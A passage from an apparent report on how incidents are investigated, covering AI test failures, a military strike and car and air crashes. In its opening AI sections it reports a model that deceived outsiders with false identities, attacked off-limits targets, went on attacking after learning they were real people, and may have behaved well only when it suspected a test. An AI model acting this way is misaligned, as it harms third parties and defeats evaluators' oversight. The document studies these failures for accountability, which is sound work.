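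AISI's own report was more balanced than the minister's statement. It described an agent that kept looking for a way through a hard task and turned to deception without being instructed to deceive. It also listed several failings by AISI. Staff had left internet access open and had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran. They had not told the model not to use the internet to approach people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. AISI said it had once judged the risk of open access acceptable and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

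Some runs also had faulty instructions, which marked the part of the network needed for the intended solution as off limits. Ten Mythos 5 runs had this fault, and in seven of them the model tried to attack the forbidden route anyway, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI thought that near-impossible tasks probably push models towards breaking rules. But the error can't be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

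Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3 per cent). The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. All seven had internet access and ran without their developers' safety filters, so the set-up alone does not explain what Mythos 5 did. The comparison is rough, though, because weaker models may have failed before they reached a point where they would have tried such action, and the faulty instructions may not have been spread evenly among the models.

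Still, no agent could have reached an outsider if the set-up had not included internet access. AISI was also running the test four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* calls the institute's report admirably thorough, but asks why AISI went ahead with the test without better live monitoring and internet controls.

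### Two sets of experiments

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published a longer analysis. AISI (2026) describes Anthropic's as independent, but the two groups had shared and discussed their findings as they went. They had agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. Six AISI researchers signed the institute's paper, and Anthropic's alignment team wrote the company's. Like the three accounts of the Hugging Face attack, these were parallel reports.

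AISI's paper covered only the model's conduct. The institute had dealt with its own security separately, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October. That division is reasonable for researchers, but it meant the state's longest published analysis of why the incident happened was about the company's product.

The central question was whether Mythos 5 had attacked a real person by mistake. In its written reasoning, the model had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by correcting the supposed mistake. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the incident transcript at the moment before the model submitted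 its malicious code and added up to 16 statements to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the responses so that nothing reached the outside world, or asked it directly whether the attack would do harm.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. If a mistaken belief had been driving the attack, correcting that belief should have stopped it, so the mistake is at best a partial explanation.

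The researchers favour motivated reasoning as the explanation, in which the model settles on a convenient conclusion and finds arguments for it. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 clearly invalid arguments of this kind, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and found that Mythos 5 made more of these errors than any other model they tested. They saw no clearly invalid argument for the opposite conclusion. The original transcript also fits this explanation. Obsolete reports that the model first ruled out one method because it would cause real-world harm, and later accepted that the consequences were "genuine" while continuing the attack.

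A figure from Anthropic's experiments seems to contradict AISI's. Before the attack began, Anthropic's researchers edited the model's notes to warn that its actions could harm real people. The chance that it would start an attack fell from 83 per cent to 13 per cent, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent of reruns, and in 5 per cent when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic calls this "momentum", meaning that the model's progress notes led it to treat its approach as settled.

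The results are compatible because AISI made its edits late, when the malicious code was ready to submit. A warning helps if it comes before the model has committed to a plan, but does little afterwards. This matters for blame because AISI had not clearly stated the limits at the start, and doing so might have prevented most of the attacks. But a model that has to be told in advance not to deceive strangers, and that continues after evidence that they are real, has a defect, and its developer is responsible for it.

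### Where the two accounts differ

In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company accepted that its model had gone beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people. It called the model's use of false identities a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in any internal evaluation. It noted that the model had pursued no goals of its own and had stayed focused on the task. In August, by contrast, the company had stressed the permissive conditions. It still described those conditions in October, but by then little about the model's behaviour was in dispute.

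Anthropic also said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, which suggests that AISI's lack of such monitoring made a difference. Anthropic's claim is open to some doubt, because Järviniemi and colleagues point to an earlier incident in which Mythos 5's invalid reasoning would probably have persuaded one of the company's monitors that no real harm was occurring. That monitor reviewed transcripts after the event, whereas Anthropic's newer live monitors can block an action as it happens, and they reliably caught the behaviour in tests that the company described in September.

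The clearest disagreement is about newer models, which both organisations found attacked much less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI could not rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. It thought this might partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in AISI's main experiment. It left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of that experiment because the model realised too often that it was in a simulation. If AISI's suspicion is right, investigators will learn less and less from rerunning a model after an incident, because the model will behave differently when it suspects a test.

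AISI's results also suggest that the problem is not Anthropic's alone. Six of the seven models in the experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear for just three models, all versions of Claude.

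AISI suspected that Mythos 5's training had carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but checking this would have required detailed information about the training process, which was outside the scope of its investigation. Although AISI had deployed the model, had the complete transcripts and could rerun the model, it still needed the developer to trace the cause to its origin. Anthropic might not have had the answer either, since it had failed to trace the earlier Claude incidents to a single root cause.

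No outside body has yet ruled on how responsibility divides between them. AISI gave METR the transcripts for an independent review, which does not appear to have been published by early December. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company withheld a model from the institute. Whatever its reason, the company could do so because AISI's access is voluntary. A government can thoroughly investigate its own use of a model, but the developer can still decline to provide the next one.

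### The strike on Minab

Much less is public about Minab. It is established that the strike hit a school on 28 February and killed about 120 children, and that US forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American software company Palantir that helps military staff sort intelligence and choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with Maven's help.

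That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. The average is little evidence of how carefully anyone checked the school, because many teams would have been working in parallel and staff may have approved some targets long before the war began. To learn how much time a person spent on this target, an investigator would need the record of its approval.

Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Only the last of these involves software, and people can rely too heavily on a system that has not malfunctioned. Outdated intelligence could also have misled an analyst working without AI. Officials who speak to reporters may have their own reasons to prefer one explanation, and nobody outside the government can check their accounts against the records. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according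 to Newsweek.

The two companies have said little that would settle the matter. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true even if the officials are right, because a program that accurately displays an old record is working as designed, although a better design might have warned users about the record's age. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

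When AISI's testing went wrong in July, the developer could read the transcripts and rerun its model. After the Minab strike, Amodei, who heads the company that made the model, could not say whether anyone had used it. In most of the AI incidents of 2026 the developer knew more than anyone else, but in this case the deployer, a military at war, knows the most.

The public record therefore does not establish that AI caused the strike. Technical attribution remains open because the record does not show whether Maven proposed or processed this target, or whether Claude contributed anything to it. Operational attribution is incomplete because, although the officials treat the strike as American, no published finding identifies the unit or the commander. The cause also remains open because the explanations in the press have not been tested against any records.

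Responsibility for the strike is only partly an open question. If US forces carried it out, it is attributable to the United States, whatever software they used, under the rule described earlier for a state's own organs. Whether it was lawful depends partly on how old the intelligence was, who gave the warnings and who saw them, because the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Evidence about the software could also help show what an individual knew. For instance, a display that hid the date of an image would count in favour of the officer who relied on it.

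### A commission that needs consent

The law of war already has a body for disputes of this kind, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission. It exists under Article 90 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that protects victims of international armed conflicts. States elect its 15 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Its task is to inquire into facts that one party alleges to be a grave breach or other serious violation of the Conventions or the Protocol.

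A chamber of seven carries out each inquiry. The Commission's president appoints five members from the Commission after consulting the parties, and each side names one ad hoc member. None of the seven may be a national of a party to the conflict. A state can't stall the inquiry by failing to name its member, because the president then fills the place from the Commission. Article 90 doesn't require unanimity and lets the Commission make its own rules of procedure.

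The chamber can ask the parties for evidence, look for more elsewhere and visit the site, but it cannot compel anyone to cooperate. It must show all its evidence to the parties, who may comment on and challenge it. If it cannot gather enough for an impartial finding, the Commission must say why, which at least puts a refusal to cooperate on record with the parties.

It seldom gets that far, because states must consent. More than 70 states have accepted the Commission's competence in advance, and any of them can request an inquiry into the conduct of another. In all other cases, the states concerned must agree to each inquiry. A state can also withdraw its acceptance, as Russia did in 2019. The Commission may not publish its findings unless all the parties to the conflict ask it to, so a state that consents can still keep an adverse finding from the public.

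The two ad hoc members have therefore had little to do. No state has ever used the Commission for a full Article 90 inquiry. The nearest it came to a case like Minab was in October 2015, after a US gunship attacked a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, called for an inquiry by the Commission, but only a state can formally request one. The Commission offered its services to the US and Afghan governments, and neither consented.

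The US military investigated itself instead. In April 2016 it published a long, redacted report that blamed human error and failures of procedure and equipment. The aircrew had believed they were firing at a different building, which the Taliban had seized. The military disciplined 16 people, none of whom faced criminal charges. MSF continued to ask for an independent inquiry, but it had a detailed account to dispute, which the families in Minab do not yet have.

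The Commission's only field investigation began in 2017. In April of that year, an explosion destroyed a vehicle of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose monitors were observing the ceasefire in eastern Ukraine. It killed an American paramedic in a part of the Luhansk region held by Russian-backed separatists. The OSCE asked the Commission to organise a forensic investigation, and the two bodies signed an agreement that replaced the Article 90 procedure. The investigation had no chamber, and neither side in the conflict named a member.

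The investigators established that the vehicle had hit an anti-vehicle mine and that the patrol had not been the intended target. They also concluded that laying the mine on a road open to civilian traffic violated the law of war. They did not name whoever had laid it, because their remit excluded assigning responsibility. This limit may be why the OSCE, whose members included both Russia and Ukraine, could accept the inquiry. It published a summary in September 2017.

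### Could the Commission take an AI case?

The Commission's competence under Article 90 does not depend on the type of weapon, so the use of Maven would not put the Minab strike outside it. The July tests, like most of the AI incidents of 2026, would be outside it because they had nothing to do with an armed conflict.

Consent would be the main obstacle for Minab. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, and none has accepted the Commission's competence, so all the parties concerned would have to agree. The procedure assumes two sides, so the United States and Israel would presumably have to share a single ad hoc member. If they all agreed, the Commission would be better placed than any one of them to combine the evidence, because Iran controls the site and whatever remains of the weapon, while the United States has the targeting records.

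The companies would have no seat and no right to comment on the evidence, since Article 90 gives both to the parties to the conflict. A chamber could ask Palantir how Maven displays the age of an image, or ask Anthropic to rerun the version of Claude in question, but either could refuse. The chamber must also disclose everything it relies on to both sides, so Iran would see any classified targeting files it used, and it is hard to imagine the Pentagon agreeing to that. An arrangement like the one in Luhansk, with a narrow technical remit and no members from either side, might be easier to accept, but it would probably not address who was responsible.

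It is unclear whether any UN inquiry has examined Minab in detail. The obvious candidate is the fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022 after the Iranian authorities' crackdown on protesters. The Council did not need Iran's consent to create it. The mission's work has not been limited to the conduct of the Iranian authorities, since in 2025 it also looked into an Israeli strike on Evin prison in Tehran. But Iran has kept the mission out of the country, and the mission has no way to get American records. A body with a mandate from the Security Council, like the panel that named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, would carry more weight, but the United States could veto its creation.

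## Automated driving crashes and the US party system

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency, investigates accidents in the air and on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. Congress requires it to determine their probable causes and recommend ways to prevent more. The NTSB can investigate companies and state agencies without their consent and subpoena records and witnesses, but it also invites the organisations involved to help, including those that may be at fault. In several of its cases since 2016, software was steering the car, and the developer, the driver and the authorities each had reason to blame one another. Proposals for an AI investigation board often take the NTSB as their model.

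### What the parties may and may not do

The NTSB has about 400 employees to deal with roughly 2,500 accidents a year, according to the agency's *The Party System*. They manage this by granting "party status" to outside organisations, such as the manufacturer of a vehicle, its operator or the agency that maintains the road. The Federal Aviation Administration is automatically a party to air accident investigations. Other organisations take part at the NTSB's discretion, and only if they can offer technical expertise.

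The parties send specialists, who join working groups on particular subjects and answer to the NTSB. The regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, bars parties from sending lawyers and, where practicable, anyone directly involved in the accident. Their representatives sign an NTSB agreement not to withhold relevant information. In return, according to NTSB guidance, a party learns early about faults it may need to correct.

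The head of each group drafts a factual report, and the parties in the group check its accuracy before it goes into a public file called the docket. NTSB staff then analyse the evidence without the parties. A party may submit its own recommendations and proposed findings of cause, which the NTSB also publishes, but cannot speak at the public meeting where the board decides.

The board has five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. They vote on the probable cause and on any changes to the staff's draft, according to NTSB (2024) guidance. A majority is enough, and members can attach concurring or dissenting statements. A party therefore cannot vote on the report or veto it, even when the report is about its own conduct.

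The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars anyone from using its report as evidence in a civil action for damages. This makes it easier for a company to cooperate, because plaintiffs cannot quote an adverse finding against it. But the bar does not cover the investigators' factual reports, which the parties help to check, so a company that expects to be sued has good reason to care about their wording.

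### The test car in Tempe

Just before 10 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists Uber, Volvo and the Arizona Department of Transportation as parties to the investigation.

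Uber gave investigators the car's record of the whole trip, including what its sensors had detected, how the software had classified each object and what the car had planned to do. It also supplied video of Vasquez, data from the tablet she used to log events, and documents on training and discipline. Investigators reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash by playing back the sensor data.

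The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then alternated between the two several times before classifying her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before braking, in case of a false alarm, and not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision.

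Uber held much of this evidence, but not all of it. The Volvo's modules had recorded the car's movements separately, and the two sets of data agreed. Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet, but the tablet's data showed no such interaction. Records that police obtained from streaming companies showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. Uber's video showed her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

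Two of the parties also ran simulations, and each got results that suited it. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision-avoidance system while its own was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber found that a later version of its software would have braked in time. The NTSB treated these results cautiously. It concluded that switching off Volvo's system had removed a layer of protection, which was true whether or not the system would have saved Herzberg.

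### Who the board named

In its report, adopted on 19 November 2019, the board determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber contributed to the crash because its procedures for assessing risk were inadequate, it supervised its drivers ineffectively and it did too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The board traced all three failings to a poor safety culture. Other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that the Arizona transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

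The three members then serving all signed the report without dissent. Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman, added a concurring statement that criticised Uber, the state of federal regulation and Herzberg's own decision to cross. He acknowledged that some readers might see his criticism of Herzberg as blaming the victim.

By the definitions used here, the NTSB's technical attribution was complete, down to the software version. Its operational attribution was also complete, since Uber was running the car and Vasquez was supervising it. Its finding of cause covered people, a company and a state agency. The board did not formally attribute responsibility, although it came close when it found that Herzberg's crossing had violated Arizona law.

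The evidence could not settle how the board should rank the causes. The board thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and Volvo's simulation suggests that its braking system would probably have done so too. By the usual test of causation, both Vasquez's inattention and Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo system may therefore count as causes. The board made Vasquez's inattention the probable cause and mentioned the switched-off system only in its findings. It could reasonably have put Uber's management first, since the company had removed the second employee from its cars the previous autumn and rarely checked the videos of the one who remained.

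The prosecutors had to decide whether anyone was criminally liable. Sheila Polk, a county attorney, handled the case against Uber because the local prosecutor's office had worked with the company. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her letter of 4 March (Polk, 2019) gave no detailed reasons and came eight months before the NTSB's report. She sent the case against the driver, Vasquez, back for further investigation. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*).

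Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the television programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. They also argued that Uber should share the blame. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested either claim. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. The criminal case established Vasquez's guilt, but no court decided how much responsibility belonged to Uber or Arizona.

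### Why Tesla lost its place

Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California. It hit a damaged crash cushion in front of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver, Walter Huang, died. The NTSB made Tesla a party to the investigation because the company's engineers could help.

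Tesla published its first statement on the crash within four days, according to Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018). On 6 April Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, telephoned Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, to explain the rules, which the company had already broken by releasing crash data. Musk said Tesla wanted to remain a party. Around 10 April the company issued another statement without consulting the NTSB, this time blaming Huang for not paying attention. Sumwalt ended its party status the next day. In a letter confirming the decision, the NTSB (2018) called the statement incomplete and said it speculated about the cause.

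Tesla gave a different account. *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation* (Korosec, 2018) reports that Tesla said it had withdrawn, which left it free to speak publicly, but also that the company was pre-empting its removal. The NTSB had enforced the same rule before, when it removed both the cargo airline UPS and its pilots' union from a crash investigation. ISHN, a safety trade magazine, explains that the rule is meant to stop a party from unfairly shaping public opinion.

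The rule is a heavy burden for a company under suspicion. The Mountain View report took 23 months, and Tesla sold cars with Autopilot throughout. If Tesla had remained a party, it could not have answered its critics on the facts of the crash without consulting the NTSB. Enforcing the rule also deprives investigators of engineers whose help they wanted.

The damage seems to have been limited in this case. Tesla remained a party to two other investigations, and its legal department kept answering technical questions about Mountain View, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020). Investigators still depended on the company for the most important evidence. The car's standard crash recorder did not show whether Autopilot was on, so they used a separate Tesla log that no commercially available tool could read. When they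 asked for studies of how drivers behaved with Autopilot on, Tesla's lawyers replied that "we don't have any data analysis on user habits". The NTSB noted that Tesla had collected a large set of data that could answer such questions.

All five board members signed the final report in February 2020. This time the probable cause listed Autopilot first, which had steered the car out of its lane because of the system's limitations. It also included Huang's failure to respond, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. Tesla's weak method of checking that drivers were paying attention was a contributing factor. The board also blamed two state agencies that were still parties to the investigation. The California Highway Patrol had failed to report damage to the crash cushion and the state's transport department had been slow to repair it, which made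 Huang's injuries worse.

Two cases are too few to show that party status protected Uber, even though the board put the driver first in Tempe and the software first in Mountain View. The cases also differed in other ways. Uber employed Vasquez to watch an experimental system that it expected to fail, whereas Huang was a customer using a finished product. The board also made harsh findings about Uber's safety culture and about two California agencies that had kept their party status, which suggests that being a party offers little protection.

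### Waymo and the school buses

The NTSB's current cases involve driverless cars. During the school year that began in 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of car safety, began investigating that autumn. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Waymo updated its software and issued a voluntary recall in December, but that the violations continued. The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026, by which time the district had counted 23 incidents, none involving a collision.

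Its preliminary findings on one incident, from 12 January, were that the Waymo car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A camera on the bus could show the car driving past, but only Waymo's records were likely to show why. The immediate cause was therefore a person's mistake rather than the software, but Waymo designed the procedure that let one wrong answer send the car past a bus. The mistake also doesn't explain the other incidents, some of which may not have involved a remote assistant.

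On the day the NTSB opened the Austin case, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the road near her school, causing minor injuries. Five days later, Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the starting speed and the braking. The comparison with a human driver is Waymo's own analysis, of a kind that a party may not publish without consulting the NTSB.

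Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's chief safety officer called the Austin inquiry a chance to give the NTSB "transparent insights" into the company's approach to safety. They also note that the NTSB has no enforcement power, though companies usually adopt its recommendations. The NTSB expected the Austin investigation to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, and does not appear to have published final findings on either case by early December 2026.

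In November, without waiting for the NTSB, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the earlier recall had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). One advantage of this division of labour is that the NTSB can criticise the regulator as well as the company. In its Mountain View report, the NTSB called NHTSA's approach to automated vehicles "misguided" for waiting until problems occurred.

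### Do the parties steer the facts?

Critics of the party system worry less about the vote than about the earlier stages, when a company's engineers help decide what the record contains. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, raised this concern in a review the NTSB commissioned in the late 1990s. It warned that parties facing expensive lawsuits have a conflict of interest, and urged the NTSB to make more use of independent experts.

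In the Tempe case, Uber, Volvo and Arizona were parties, so they could check the factual reports in their groups and propose findings. Neither Vasquez nor Herzberg's family was a party, although the board named Vasquez and Herzberg in its account of the causes. Parties must have technical expertise, which largely explains this but favours organisations over individuals. The evidence that Vasquez was distracted was strong, but she had no engineers of her own to argue that the system's design or the decision to leave her alone in the car should be listed first among the causes.

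The NTSB defends the party system by saying it could not do the work without it. Only Uber could readily explain why its software kept changing its classification of Herzberg. Much of the evidence against Uber also came from its own files, which showed that it had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy in less than a year, but it could not document how often it checked the videos of its drivers. Uber probably would not have published these findings if it had controlled the inquiry.

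The defence is convincing on access, but a party can still leave information out. Investigators can check one party's data against another's, as they did with Uber and Volvo, only when someone else holds a copy. They also have to know what to ask for. METR's investigators had the same difficulty at OpenAI, where a wider set of transcripts revealed tampering that they had missed. Unlike METR, the NTSB can compel an answer, and no party can redact its conclusions.

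A standard record of what driving software does would make investigators less dependent on manufacturers. In 2017 the NTSB called for such a record and for a requirement that the data be readily available to investigators. By February 2020 the NTSB considered the government's response unacceptable. NHTSA has since required companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems, but a crash report is not a readable log. Even with such a log, the investigators in Tempe would have needed Uber's engineers to explain how the software predicted where a person would walk.

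## Air crashes that states dispute: EgyptAir 990 and Flight MH17

The NTSB can compel an American company to hand over its records, but it has no such power over a foreign government. After an international air crash, the wreckage, the airline and the manufacturer may be in three different countries. States handle these investigations under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Egypt took part in the investigation of the 1999 crash of EgyptAir Flight 990, in which an Egyptian pilot came under suspicion. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 in 2014, at least five bodies examined the case, and Russia, the accused state, had a different status in each.

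### Who investigates under Annex 13

The state where the crash happened leads the investigation and may hand all or part of it to another state, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. If the aircraft comes down in international waters, the state that registered it leads. The states of registration, operation, design and manufacture may each send an accredited representative. Companies cannot appoint representatives, so Boeing's engineers, for example, attend as advisers to the American representative.

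An accredited representative can examine the wreckage, help to read the flight recorders, suggest lines of questioning and join the discussions of cause. According to the UK's air accident investigator, the AAIB, representatives must hand over all relevant information and keep the inquiry's progress confidential unless the lead state agrees otherwise. A state whose only connection to the crash is that its citizens died has fewer rights. According to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that administers the Convention, that state's expert may visit the scene and see the facts that the lead state has approved for release.

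The lead state writes the report, and the other states have no vote on it and cannot block its findings. But it must send them a draft, and if they object, it must either change the text or, at their request, append their comments. Jordan's rules, which follow Annex 13, allow 60 days for comments. According to the country's aviation regulator, CARC, the rules limit appended comments to technical points on which the states could not agree.

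Annex 13 says the sole purpose of the investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. The lead state should publish a final report within 12 months if it can. Disputed cases usually take much longer.

### EgyptAir 990: one recording, two explanations

On 31 October 1999 EgyptAir 990, a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo, crashed into the Atlantic about 60 miles south of Nantucket, killing all 217 people on board. Because the crash was in international waters, Egypt was entitled to lead the investigation, but it handed the task to the NTSB and sent representatives. An EgyptAir engineer and an official from the Egyptian aviation authority joined the group that studied how the aircraft had flown. *Group Chairman's Aircraft Performance Study* (O'Callaghan, 2000) lists the other members as coming from Boeing, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and the US aviation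 regulator.

Two weeks after the crash, this arrangement almost ended. The cockpit recording had made American officials suspect a crime, and the NTSB prepared to hand the case to the FBI, whose criminal investigation would not have had to include an Egyptian representative. Egypt objected, and the NTSB kept the case.

Both teams worked from the same recorders. When the captain left the cockpit, the relief first officer, Gameel Al-Batouty, remained at the controls. He said quietly in Arabic, "I rely on God". The autopilot disconnected, and seconds later the throttles moved to idle and the nose went down. Al-Batouty repeated the phrase several times. The captain came back and asked what was happening. Then someone cut the fuel to both engines, and the two elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, began to move in opposite directions. The captain called out, "Pull with me".

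On a 767, the captain's control column drives the left elevator and the first officer's drives the right. The two elevators normally move together, but the link between them gives way if the pilots push and pull hard enough against each other. On Flight 990, the left elevator was moving to raise the nose and the right one to lower it. The NTSB took this to mean that the captain was pulling while Al-Batouty was still pushing. The Egyptian team thought that two of the three hydraulic actuators on the right elevator could have failed, which would have forced it down whatever the pilots did. The captain's words "Pull with me" fit both accounts, since he could have been telling a colleague to stop pushing or asking for help with controls that would not respond.

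The investigators tried to settle this with tests and simulations. At Boeing they measured the force needed to move the two columns apart, first on a normal control system and then on one modified to imitate various faults. The NTSB concluded that no fault it had examined would have produced the recorded movements, and that the pilots could have recovered from any of them. It also relied on the fact that Al-Batouty sounded no alarm and did not answer the captain's questions.

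The Egyptians replied that "I rely on God" is an everyday expression. They pointed to sheared rivets in the recovered linkage of the right elevator, which the NTSB attributed to the impact. They considered Boeing's data on the elevator system unreliable and complained that the United States had withheld radar data they needed to test whether Al-Batouty had dived to avoid another object. In August 2000 Egyptian officials were still asking for more work on the elevator controls, according to WUSF's *Egypt Air* (2000).

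The NTSB adopted its report, *EgyptAir Flight 990*, in March 2002, more than 28 months after the crash. It attributed the crash to the relief first officer's "flight control inputs" but did not determine the reason for them. The Egyptian team had written in its own analysis, of about 200 pages, that a double actuator failure was consistent with the recorded data. The aviation journalist Learmount wrote in *The Egyptians and the Americans will never agree on EgyptAir 990* that the two sides' interpretations agreed only on the aircraft's flight path.

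Deliberate action by one pilot is the stronger explanation because it accounts for the throttles, the fuel and the elevators, while failed actuators account only for the elevators. Egypt conceded in its own report that it could not reach a definitive conclusion about the mechanical cause. But the NTSB never established a motive, and it attributed the control movements to the pilot without saying whether he had meant to crash. This restraint suited an inquiry that was not supposed to apportion blame, but it did not persuade Egypt to accept the finding, because its implication was clear.

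Egypt's part in the investigation improved the argument, because its engineers had seen the data and could name a component and a type of failure for the NTSB to test. The remaining disagreement was partly about Boeing's knowledge of its own aircraft. A state or deployer that disputes an AI developer's rerun of its own model would be in much the same position as Egypt.

### SilkAir 185 and Ethiopian 302

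In December 1997 SilkAir 185, a Boeing 737 flying from Jakarta to Singapore, dived into a river in Sumatra, killing all 104 people on board. Both recorders had stopped before the dive, so investigators had far less to interpret. Indonesia led the investigation, and in December 2000 its committee reported that it could not determine the cause. The NTSB, which took part because the United States was the state of design and manufacture, commented that the evidence was consistent with deliberate action by a pilot, most likely the captain. In 2004 a jury in Los Angeles, which was not allowed to hear either agency's conclusions, blamed a defective valve in the rudder controls.

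In this case the lead state's report was inconclusive and the dissenting state had a definite explanation, the reverse of EgyptAir. In both cases the Americans favoured the explanation that cleared an American aircraft, so outsiders had reason to want someone else to check the Americans' tests. This pattern does not prove bias, because the same investigators had spent much of the 1990s establishing that the 737's rudder valve could jam and had caused other crashes.

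Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Ethiopia led the investigation as the state of occurrence, registration and operation. Its final report, published in December 2022, attributed the crash to MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The American and French investigators agreed about the role of MCAS.

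Ethiopia attributed the sensor failure to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, also thought the report paid too little attention to the crew's actions. According to the NTSB, Ethiopia linked to an outdated version of the agency's comments instead of appending them, so the NTSB published the comments itself. Annex 13 has no penalty for a lead state that does this.

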